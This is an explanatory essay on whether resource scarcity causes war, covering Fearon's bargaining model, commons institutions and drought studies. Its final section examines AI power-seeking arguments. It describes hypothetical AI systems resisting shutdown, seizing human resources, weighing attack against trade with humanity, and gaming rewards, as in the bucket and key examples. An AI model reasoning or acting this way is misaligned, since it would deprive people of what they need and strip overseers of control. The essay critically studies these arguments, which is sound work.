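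A dry country can also import food instead of growing it. Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of water, so a ship carrying 50,000 tonnes of wheat saves the buyer about 50 million tonnes of water. The geographer Tony Allan called this "virtual water" and argued that it explained why the Middle East had run short of water without fighting over it. This is the market optimists' best argument, but it applies only to governments that can pay for the imports, and it doesn't help a herder whose well is dry.

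Unequal power can also keep the peace, though not always fairly. Turkey controls the headwaters of the Euphrates and has a stronger army than Syria or Iraq, so they have had little choice but to accept its dams. Egypt is downstream of Ethiopia on the Nile but has the stronger army. It long discouraged Ethiopia from building on the river, and its leaders hinted at war. Ethiopia still opened a giant dam in September 2025 without Egypt's agreement, and Egypt did not attack. By then the reservoir was full, and destroying the dam would have flooded Sudan.

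### Why counts of water violence still rise

Gleick describes a dramatic recent increase in violence connected with water. This is consistent with water wars being rare, because he counts individual incidents, most of which don't involve one state attacking another for a river. He sorts the incidents into three categories. Water is a trigger when people fight over access to it, as in recent deadly disputes in Chad and Madagascar. It is a weapon when someone uses it to do harm, for example by cutting off a city's supply or flooding a valley. Water systems are a casualty when fighters damage them in a war about something else, as when bombs hit desalination plants in the Middle East.

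Only the trigger category bears directly on whether scarcity causes violence. The weapon and casualty categories can grow simply because there are more wars near cities, dams and pumping stations. Walton (2026), in *The Troubling Rise in Water Violence*, names Kyiv, Khan Younis and Khartoum as places where war now threatens civilians' water, and none of those wars began over water. Incidents can also be hard to classify, since an army that blows up a dam may be destroying its enemy's power supply, flooding a road or both. Journalists and people with phones now report more incidents too, so each one is more likely to enter the data.

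Some of the increase may still come from real disputes over access. Michel, Gedan and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Areas Where Water Scarcity Intensifies Risks of Conflict* that such disputes can drive conflict directly, but that scarcity more often raises the risk in combination with other pressures. Homer-Dixon made a similar point about scarcity in general.

### Value against shortage

Within countries, the evidence links violence more consistently to resources that are valuable and easy to seize than to resources that are scarce. Researchers have found in many natural experiments that when the price of oil or hand-dug minerals rises, armed groups become more violent in the places that produce them. The evidence that poor harvests lead to fighting is much less consistent, and where falling crop prices lead to it, the reason seems to be that armed groups can recruit more cheaply, not that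 people are competing for food. Land is the main exception. In the meta-analysis, scarce land is associated with conflict, and herders and farmers in the Sahel fight over pasture when the rains fail.

Neither a resource's value nor its scarcity predicts war between states well. Oil is extremely valuable and water is indispensable, but governments seldom fight major wars to get either. How difficult the resource is to hold and use seems to matter more, which is why oil beside a border is more likely to lead to war than oil in general. Applying this research to AI therefore means asking whether chips and power stations are easy to take and keep, as well as whether they are scarce.

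Worldwide scarcity is part of what makes a local deposit valuable. If exporters cut production and the price of oil doubles, drivers everywhere feel the shortage, but the rapacity mechanism predicts more violence in the towns that have the oil. A study limited to places short of fuel would miss that violence.

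## Why most disputes over resources do not become wars

Governments, companies and villages constantly argue over rivers, oil fields and pasture, but very few of these arguments end in war. The political scientist James Fearon gave what is now the standard explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so if two sides could foresee its result, both would be better off agreeing to that result in advance without fighting. An explanation of a war over oil or water must therefore show what stopped the two sides from making a deal, as well as that both badly wanted the resource.

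### The range of peaceful deals

Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, both claim an oil field worth V. If they fight, A wins the whole field with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, war is worth pV − a to A and (1 − p)V − b to B.

Now suppose they negotiate, and A gets a share worth x. A prefers this to war if x is more than pV − a. B keeps V − x, and prefers this to war if V − x is more than (1 − p)V − b, which means x is less than pV + b. Both sides therefore prefer any x between pV − a and pV + b to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has a width of a + b, the total loss they avoid by not fighting.

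If the field is worth 100, A's chance of winning is 0.6 and war costs each side 15, then any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both sides than war. A split of 60 to 40, for example, leaves each side 15 better off than war would on average. If the price of oil then doubles and the field is worth 200, the range becomes 105 to 135. A can demand much more than before, but B can concede it and do no worse than in a war, because the field has doubled in value. The range is still 30 wide, so higher stakes alone do not cause war, and neither does a shortage that only makes a resource more valuable.

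Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must be willing to take half the field over an even chance of all or nothing. And they must be able to divide the field, or pay each other to make up the difference.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of war. Fearon thinks leaders who shift those costs onto others are very important in practice, but he leaves them out. To add them, suppose war would bring A's ruler a personal gain of 20, perhaps from smuggling, while soldiers and civilians bear the costs. Then a is −20. A's ruler will accept no less than 80 and B will concede no more than 75, so no deal is possible. This may describe some rebel commanders in Sierra Leone, who could live off diamonds for as long as the war lasted.

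### Misjudging the other side

Each side knows things about itself that the other does not, such as how well its army fights or how much hardship its people will bear. Fearon calls this private information. Suppose A believes that its chance of winning is 0.7, while B believes that A's chance is only 0.5:

| | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field worth 100, both believe 0.6 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
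| Field worth 200, both believe 0.6 | 105 | 135 | 30 |
| Field worth 100, A believes 0.7 and B 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Field worth 200, A believes 0.7 and B 0.5 | 125 | 115 | None |

Two sides that disagree about their strength can still find a deal when the resource is worth 100, but the same disagreement rules out every deal when it is worth 200. As Fearon notes, the cost of war matters relative to the prize. A more valuable resource is therefore more dangerous, but only when there is already another problem, such as this disagreement. This may partly explain why violence increases in oil towns when the price of oil rises.

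Two sides that can talk to each other may still go to war, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A and B dispute a field worth 100, and war would cost each of them 15. B thinks there is one chance in four that A has a strong army, which would win with probability 0.8. Otherwise A has an ordinary army, which would win with probability 0.6. A would settle for 65 if its army is strong and 45 if it is ordinary. If B offers 65, it keeps 35 for certain. If B offers 45, it has a 75 per cent chance of keeping 55 and a 25 per cent chance of a war that would leave it with 5 on average. The low offer is worth 42.5 on average, so B makes it and accepts the risk of war. A cannot prevent this by announcing that its army is strong, because it would announce the same thing with an ordinary army in order to get 65.

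Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far recent reforms had improved their army. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's boasts about its soldiers, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it. The Tsar made no serious concessions, and Japan attacked.

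Private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting reveals it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Learning more can also make war more likely. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more certain that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

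### When a promise cannot bind

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them cannot be trusted to keep a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is most dangerous when the balance of power is about to change.

Suppose the oil field is worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years, and a war now would permanently settle who owns it. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.3 next year, when B's new air force is ready. War still costs each side 15.

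If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 15 = 585. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B will be stronger and will concede at most 0.3 × 900 + 15 = 285, because it would rather fight than concede more. Peace is therefore worth at most 385 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting, because each would be 15 better off if A got 600 in total and B got 400 without a war. But B would have to hand over the full 100 this year and another 500 later, when A could no longer force it to give up more than 285. B would gladly sign a contract that bound it to do so, but no court can enforce one between countries. Fearon stresses that the declining side, here A, fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

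In general, with V₁ at stake now, V₂ at stake later, and A's chance of winning falling from p₁ to p₂, A fights if

p₁(V₁ + V₂) − a > V₁ + p₂V₂ + b.

Powell finds that a change in power has to be large and rapid to cause war in this way. If A's chance fell only to 0.55, peace could be worth up to 610 to A, and the two sides could still reach a deal. The stakes also matter. If the field were worth 10 now and 90 later, with everything else the same, war would be worth 45 to A and peace up to 52. B, the rising side, might also give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack, for example by selling half its new aircraft.

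A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did, and the field is worth 100. A will attack unless it gets at least 65, but B will attack if A gets more than 55. The gunslingers cannot build trust through repeated dealings, because the first betrayal kills one of them.

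A disputed resource can itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. An oil field that pays for an army raises the same difficulty, since a country that gives up half of it to avoid a war may strengthen its rival's army and so help it to demand more later.

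Powell adds that two sides may also go to war because peace is expensive. In the first example, they save 30 between them by not fighting. If guarding the border against each other would cost them more than 30 in total, and a decisive war would end that expense, peace no longer saves them anything.

### Prizes that nobody can split

Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some prizes cannot be divided. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, a position only one of them could hold. But Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots, as some Mafia families apparently do to allocate construction contracts.

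Powell goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. A war over a throne is like a destructive lottery. Both sides would do better with a real lottery at the same odds, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Powell compares this to two companies that choose binding arbitration because it is cheaper than going to court, which works only if the loser cannot sue anyway.

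Oil, grain and water are easy to divide, so indivisibility should rarely matter for resources. Absolute scarcity can be an exception. Suppose a well yields 100 buckets a day and two villages each need 60 to survive. Half the water would not keep either village alive, so each may prefer to fight for all of it. Drawing lots would still kill fewer people than fighting, but the losing village would have no reason to accept the result. The problem disappears if either village can buy water or food elsewhere, so it should arise only in places that are both very poor and cut off.

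*War Is in the Error Term* makes a more basic objection to the whole approach. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The same amount of uncertainty can end in war or in peace, so explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had accepted part of this. Private information and the lack of a world government are always present, so they cannot explain why only some disputes become wars. He suggested looking at things that vary, such as how fast power is shifting and how much war would cost. The model is therefore more useful for working out when a shortage is dangerous than for explaining any single war.

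### How a shortage can upset a deal

A shortage can reduce what a side loses by fighting. If a drought leaves A's young men with no crops to tend, A's losses from fighting might fall from 15 to 5. The bargaining range then shrinks from 45–75 to 55–75, but it does not disappear. The opportunity-cost mechanism therefore does not fully explain war, because the government could in principle buy off the rebels it now finds harder to defeat.

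However, an existing deal may no longer work. If the two sides had been splitting the field equally, A will now want at least 55. They have to renegotiate, perhaps in a hurry, and B may not know how desperate A has become. A drought that hurt both sides equally would be less disruptive. Mach and colleagues suggest something similar, that an economic shock can break up a bargain between groups if it hurts some much more than others.

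A shortage can also shift the balance of power. A failed harvest may leave a government unable to pay its soldiers while foreign money keeps the rebels supplied. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 fits the commitment problem well, because the danger came from how fast the oil shortage was weakening Japan. With about two years of oil left, its navy would become weaker every month, so any peace it accepted later would probably be worse than one it accepted now.

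The effect is less clear if a shortage makes people care less about the future. Farmers and herders who expect to deal with each other for decades have a good reason to keep this year's agreement, but a family whose animals are dying may break it. Impatience also weakens the motive for preventive war, however. If A cared only a tenth as much about later years as about this one, a war now would be worth 0.6 × (100 + 90) − 15 = 99 to A, while peace could be worth up to 128.5, so A would leave B alone.

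A shortage can even make conflict less likely. Mach and colleagues note that it sometimes leads people to cooperate to share what is left, and that people may fight less when they have to spend more time finding food.

### Rules for sharing

If wars happen because people misjudge each other or cannot rely on promises, institutions that let people see what others are doing and rely on their promises should prevent some wars. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many such institutions in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She was answering a popular argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who claimed in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the state or a private owner takes control.

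One of Ostrom's cases was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen had sometimes fought over the best places to put their nets. In the 1970s they worked out a system in which they listed the fishing sites every September and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. This let them share sites that only one boat could use at a time. The system was also easy to enforce, because a fisherman whose turn it was at a good site would soon notice if someone else had taken it, and the others would back him up.

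Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have shared irrigation water in a similar way for centuries. They take water in a fixed order, so the next farmer in line is usually watching, and a court of farmers hears complaints every week. Ostrom found that lasting institutions tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, mild penalties for a first offence, and a cheap way to settle disputes.

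These arrangements address the causes of war in Fearon's model quite directly. Monitoring lets people see what others are doing, and the court makes it risky to break a promise. In Darfur, chiefs did this work, but the government abolished their official powers some thirty years before the war.

Ostrom's cases cannot show how often such rules prevent violence, because she chose them for being well documented. None involved more than about 15,000 people or crossed a national border. Some failed, including two other Turkish fisheries. People who already trust one another may also find it easier to agree on rules, and might have stayed at peace without them. Better tests come from programmes and projects that reached some places before others.

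### Jobs, insurance and irrigation

India guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage. In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, Fetzer (2020) tested whether this guarantee weakened the link between bad harvests and violence. He compared how violence responded to the monsoon in the same districts before and after the programme began. According to SabrangIndia, the study focused on ten states with a history of Maoist insurgency.

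Before the programme, poor rains meant lower wages and more violence, but afterwards the link between rain and violence disappeared. Fetzer, in *Non-Technical Summary*, also shows that people used the programme as insurance, with participation rising by almost half a per cent for each 1 per cent fall in monsoon rainfall. Wages stopped depending on rainfall too, which helped labourers who had never signed up. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* puts the reduction in conflict at 30 to 50 per cent and says it took two years to appear.

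*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* also finds a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but mostly in districts where the local government was already able to run the programme. There is evidence that violence rose at first, possibly because villagers began giving the police more information about the rebels. A safety net's effect on violence therefore seems to depend on state capacity, which the experts in Mach and colleagues' study ranked among the main influences on conflict.

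Insurance has had similar results in East Africa. In Kenya, herders can buy a policy that pays out automatically when satellites show a drought. *Insuring Peace* compares areas that got the scheme earlier with areas that got it later, between 2001 and 2020, and finds that the insurance strongly reduced the conflict that droughts caused. Herders who received payouts had steadier incomes and less need to move their animals.

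Relieving a shortage does not remove herders' other reasons for raiding. In *Weathering conflict*, Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues found that scarce pasture in Kenya and Ethiopia led to more conflict in dry seasons, but abundant pasture led to more conflict in the rainy seasons that followed. Insurance reduced conflict on average. Payments after a drought lowered it, but being insured raised it when pasture was plentiful. This may be because insured herders keep more animals or take more risks to get them.

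Irrigation protects harvests from low rainfall. In *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2021) studied 201 Indonesian districts from 1998 to 2014. The average district had about nine violent incidents a year. When growing-season rainfall was one standard deviation lower, a district with average irrigation had about 0.3 more incidents. This effect was about 36 per cent smaller in a district with one standard deviation more irrigation.

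Districts with irrigation dams may differ from others in many ways, so Gatti and colleagues checked whether hydropower dams had the same effect. Politics probably influences where governments build both kinds, but hydropower dams do not water crops. They did not weaken the link between rain and violence, which suggests that irrigation itself made the difference. Irrigation mattered most for disputes over land and other resources, vigilante attacks and clashes with the police. It made no clear difference to ethnic violence. Heather Sarsons's earlier study of Hindu–Muslim riots in India similarly found that dams protected harvests from drought but did not weaken the link between rain and riots.

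The 36 per cent figure is uncertain. The estimated effect of rainfall in a district with average irrigation was about the same size as its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero. Irrigation weakened the effect of rain on the rice harvest by only about 10 per cent. If rain affected violence only through rice, we might expect the two percentages to be similar. Either the estimates are imprecise or irrigation reduces violence in some other way too. Many of the incidents were also much smaller than armed conflicts as UCDP defines them.

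*Irrigation and conflict* studies a case closer to war, the Kurdish conflict in south-eastern Turkey. It divides the region into small squares and follows them from 1985 to 2019. After irrigation arrived in a square, there were fewer clashes and fewer people joined the insurgents. As the political ecologists would expect, the benefit was much smaller where a few people owned most of the land and so received most of the water's value.

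These programmes mostly made fighting less attractive or kept people from having to move. None of them helped two sides agree on how to share a resource. They are good evidence that lost income can lead to violence and that governments can reduce that risk, but much weaker evidence for Fearon's claim that wars happen when bargaining fails.

### A share of power

Political representation comes closer to solving the commitment problem. A group with ministers in the government can find out what the government is planning and has some power to stop it from breaking a promise.

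The best evidence that political representation matters is Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn's finding that drought increased violence between African herders and farmers less where herders had more say in national government. Development aid projects generally made little difference. McGuirk and Nunn combined maps of where herding and farming peoples traditionally lived with data on rainfall and violence from 1989 to 2018. The extra violence came in the wet season, when crops were in the fields, not in the dry season, when herders usually graze their animals on farmland by agreement. This is what we would expect if drought had disrupted that long-standing agreement.

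Nina von Uexkull and colleagues studied ethnic groups in Africa and Asia in *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing-season drought* (2016). Under most conditions, drought had little effect on whether a group took up arms against the state. But in very poor countries, drought made continued fighting more likely for groups that depended on farming and for groups excluded from political power. The finding is more about existing wars lasting longer than about new ones starting.

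Neither study can show that giving a group more power would have the same effect, because governments do not choose at random which groups to include. They may share power with groups they already trust and exclude those they are already fighting. Excluded groups may also be poorer and live on drier land. These conditions, rather than exclusion itself, could explain the conflict.

### Does anything matter besides existing danger?

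Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, tested this possibility using global data for 1991 to 2015. The study compared 66 social, political and environmental factors that researchers had suggested might make drought more or less dangerous. Most earlier studies had looked at one or two.

The results of such studies often depend on how the researcher divides up the data, so Michelini divided it in many ways. Eight regions, three types of conflict, four sizes of map square, and 14 combinations of time period and delay gave 1,344 possible versions of the analysis. Some had too little violence to analyse, which left about 910 for the main results.

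Michelini also used a machine-learning model to estimate each place's baseline conflict risk from the same 66 factors and the place's history of conflict. The aim was to see whether factors such as democracy or infant mortality changed the effect of drought in their own right, or only because they affected this baseline risk.

There was only modest evidence that drought affected the likelihood of conflict more in some places than in others. About 25 per cent of versions of the analysis showed a significant difference at the 10 per cent level, compared with the 10 per cent or so expected by chance. The evidence was much stronger for the number of deaths, with nearly every version showing a difference between places.

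Baseline conflict risk was the only condition that explained this variation with any consistency. It significantly changed the effect of drought on deaths in 17.7 per cent of versions, and no other factor did so in more than 10 per cent. When Michelini left baseline risk out, a few other factors became more prominent, including population (11.5 per cent of versions) and, for violence between non-state groups, farming intensity (11.6 per cent). This suggests that these factors had mattered mainly by raising baseline risk.

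Even a place's baseline risk of conflict made little difference to how deadly drought was. For each extra percentage point of risk, the effect of drought on deaths typically grew by about 0.25 per cent. A drought would raise the death toll only 7 or 8 per cent more in a place with a 40 per cent risk of conflict than in one with a 10 per cent risk. In at least a quarter of versions of the analysis, higher risk made drought less deadly. Michelini concludes that drought plays only a small part in armed conflict, even after allowing for differences between places.

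If this is right, good government seems to limit the damage from drought mostly by making violence less likely in wet and dry years alike. The council in the imaginary village worked differently, because it left the baseline risk unchanged and mattered only when water ran low. Michelini found no political or social factor that consistently worked that way across the world.

This weakens the claim that particular institutions break a special link between scarcity and war. Institutions still matter, because weak government and exclusion help create the baseline risk of conflict. Michelini suggests that general efforts to prevent conflict may also reduce the danger from drought. On average, the experts surveyed by Mach and colleagues gave a 67 per cent chance that investment in addressing the known causes of conflict could reduce the risk related to climate.

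Michelini's result is provisional, partly because each version of the model included only the ten factors that best predicted how many people would die. A factor that made drought more dangerous but did little to predict deaths overall would usually have been left out. Baseline risk was the strongest predictor, so it had more chances to turn out significant than the others. Even so, 17.7 per cent is not far above the 10 per cent expected by chance, so baseline risk is itself far from a dependable moderator.

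The data may also be too coarse to detect the institutions that matter most. Michelini had only national figures for some factors and had to apply them to every square in a country. Global datasets rarely record whether a village has a working council or a drought insurance scheme. The studies in India and Kenya could measure such things directly and followed the same places as a programme arrived. Those studies are better evidence that a particular programme worked in a particular place, while Michelini's is better evidence that no single condition explains the effect of drought everywhere.

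## What AI power-seeking arguments assume about resources

Research on war usually starts with people who already want the same land, water or oil. Anyone who expects AI to clash with humans must first explain why it would seek more resources than its owners give it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess to explain why an AI might seek power. He developed the example further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). With more computing power the robot could search through more moves, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. In a lecture on the 2008 paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro,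 2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, and argued that more of them would help with almost any goal.

Omohundro thought resources could be acquired without violence, and he listed trade among the ways to get them from others, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder. His remedy was to build AI with cooperative goals and to create laws and enforcement like those that usually stop human sociopaths from doing harm. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that people are evidence against his theory, since many turn down high-powered careers and do not want to improve themselves in his sense. Omohundro has to assume that AI would differ from these people, or that they would change if they became superintelligent, but he gives no real evidence for either.

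In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with all sorts of goals file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without feeling an urge to file them.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligent system would want more resources even if it already had plenty. It could use extra matter and energy to run faster, make backups or build defences, and self-copying spacecraft would make distant resources easy to collect. Even a system that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32. This example works only if the checking requires no sacrifice that matters to the system. If it had to risk a fight with humans to get the resources, another recount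 would hardly be worth it. Bostrom himself made exceptions for agents that cannot get resources easily and for agents with rivals of similar strength.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, revised in 2022, treats resources as one form of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises his argument in a series of steps, none of which mentions a shortage. The first steps are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. The later steps are that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that eventually all of humanity will lose power, and that this will be a catastrophe.

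In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI to use the Earth for its own purposes and people to die as a result, perhaps from the heat of its power plants and computers. They add that the AI would have a reason to stop humans from building a rival AI.

### The argument in five premises

These accounts differ in emphasis, but the part about resources comes down to five premises:

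1. A future AI system has goals that reach far beyond a single task or place.
2. More resources would help it achieve those goals, so it tries to get more.
3. Humans hold or need some of the same resources.
4. Judged by its own goals, the system does better by taking those resources than by trading for them or leaving them alone.
5. It is able to take them.

If all five premises are true, people lose things they need. Omohundro and Bostrom argue mainly for the second. Carlsmith focuses more on why people would build such a system and whether it could disempower everyone.

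Scarcity plays a less direct role in this argument than in theories of war. In Homer-Dixon's theory, people suffer because a resource runs low, whereas an AI with an unbounded goal would want more however much it had. If it valued every paperclip equally, its millionth tonne of steel would be worth as much to it as its first. It would always face what economists call relative scarcity, but because this follows from its goal, calling it scarcity adds nothing to premises 1 and 2.

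### Taking, trading or leaving alone

Some writers deny the fourth premise. The physicist Frank Tipler thinks resources are so abundant that powerful AI would leave humanity alone, and others expect it to cooperate because it would gain from trade. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine both ideas.

In the model, an agent acts in a universe divided into regions. It gives each region a score and tries to maximize the total. Some of its actions consume resources and others produce them, and it can use resources collected in one region to act in another. Humans live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to that region if nothing that happens there changes the region's score.

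Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the human region, has a cheap lunch available there, and could do better elsewhere with the extra resources than without them. Then all of its best strategies include collecting resources from the human region.

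An agent that cares somewhat about the human region may still interfere. Let u be the best score it can get elsewhere without the extra resources, U its score elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that events in the human region can add to or take from its total. It will collect resources there whenever

U > u + Δ.

An agent will interfere if the extra resources raise its score elsewhere from 100 to 130 and its concern for the human region is worth at most 20. If that concern could be worth 40, the theorem does not show whether the agent will interfere.

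Collecting resources need not hurt anyone, since a few solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy the theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more alarming result in an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m digits, each starting as 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, which destroys the digit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions contain at least m zeros, it burns every digit in the human region or all but one. If it cares about the human region, it burns the digits there or changes them to 1s until at most one 0 is left. Either way, it does not leave the region as the humans would want it.

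The condition about zeros matters because the agent strips the human region completely only when its demand for digits is greater than the supply. If the region has 100 digits and there are only ten 0s elsewhere, the agent can get a perfect score by burning ten digits, and it gains nothing from burning the other 90.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that an agent can use both distant and nearby resources. An argument that it would leave the Earth alone has to show that the Earth's resources would take more resources to collect than they are worth to the agent. That depends on physical supply and on how much the agent would give up by sparing people. Their agent trades as long as trade yields more than force. They think this would protect people only if the AI were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

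The model supports premise 4 only for an agent that can take resources easily. In the Bit Universe, the agent never meets resistance or has to bargain for the digits it takes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent always finds the best possible strategy, which no real system could do, and that the model poorly suits contests between agents of similar power.

Carl Shulman argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that an AI's strength affects its motive for fighting as well as its chance of winning. An AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less reason to attack when it compares what it would expect from conflict with what it would expect from cooperation. Suppose humans hold resources worth 100 to an AI, trade would bring it 40, and fighting would use up 15. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect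 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 from fighting, so it attacks. With a 50 per cent chance, it can expect only 35, so it trades. Premises 4 and 5 therefore tend to hold or fail together.

A peaceful outcome could still be very bad for people. If humans and an AI were dividing 100 units of resources, and the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning them all in a fight that would do it damage worth only 1 unit, it could expect to gain 98 units by fighting. Humans would have to give up at least that much to avoid the fight. In Fearon's bargaining model, both sides can prefer a deal to war even when the weaker side's share is too small to live on.

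### Three routes to harm

Writers on AI risk often switch between three ways a resource-seeking AI could harm people, and only one of them involves competition for a scarce resource.

| Route | Does it need a shortage? | Does it need rivalry over a resource? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking what people use | Yes, relative to the AI's demand | Yes | Seizing farmland or an oil field |
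| Disabling people who could interfere | No | No, the dispute is about control | Preventive war |
| Ruining human habitat as a side effect | No | No | A factory that poisons a river |

An AI that takes people's electricity, land or chips follows the first route. This route requires that one side's use leaves less for the other and that the AI's demand exceeds the spare supply. Building more power stations would help if that demand had a limit. Otherwise, people would be safe only if the AI stood to lose more than it gained by taking their share.

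The chess robot that stops its owner from unplugging it is an example of the second route. Even with unlimited free electricity, it could not win games once switched off. This route does not use premise 3, because people need not own anything the AI wants, only be able to shut it down, change its goals or build a competitor. The route resembles the commitment problem, in which a state attacks because it cannot trust the terms it would get later. More chips would not remove this danger and might help people build the competitor sooner.

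Arguments about side effects assume even less about resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine an AI that is trying to cure cancer and fills the biosphere with robotic laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares's overheated planet is another example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that a system can be dangerous without being hostile. The AI would not be competing for a habitable climate, though one could call that climate a scarce resource it is using up. To cause the harm, it would only have to operate on a huge scale and give too little weight to the people living nearby. The nearest human parallel is pollution, which research on armed conflict mostly leaves out.

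A guaranteed supply of everything the AI could use would therefore close off only the first route.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Premise 2 has attracted the most mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn future rewards from it. In the simplified version that Thorstad gives,

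Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the most the agent can earn by starting in state s and acting perfectly, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power is about the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for a more patient agent. E means the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

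Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that if you assign any set of rewards to the states in every possible order, at least as many orders favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer.

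Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with three states and stay in any one of them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the three states in 24 ways. Shutting down is best only when it has the reward of 4, which happens in six of them, so entering the room is best in the other 18. If the room had 99 states and every reward were different, shutting down would be best in only one case in a hundred.

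The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorems do not show that humans would lose what the agent gained, so premises 3 and 4 need separate support. They also assume that the agent acts perfectly, and do not describe how it got its goals.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims often called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with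 it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders can reply that they are worried about systems that lack such scruples or have only weak ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's inequality covers systems with weak scruples, because an agent's concern for people is sure to protect them only if it outweighs everything the agent could gain by ignoring it. The dispute is then about how strongly trained systems will care about people.

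Thorstad accepts that AI will be misaligned to some degree, but by this he means that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He also describes real failures. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that many of these systems were very simple, and that none of the failures comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity.

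Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand instructions better. He tested a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell by asking GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is a fair answer to people who expect AI to take every instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would act on its own over a long task. Thorstad himself says that a system with the goal of disempowering people would have no reason to admit it.

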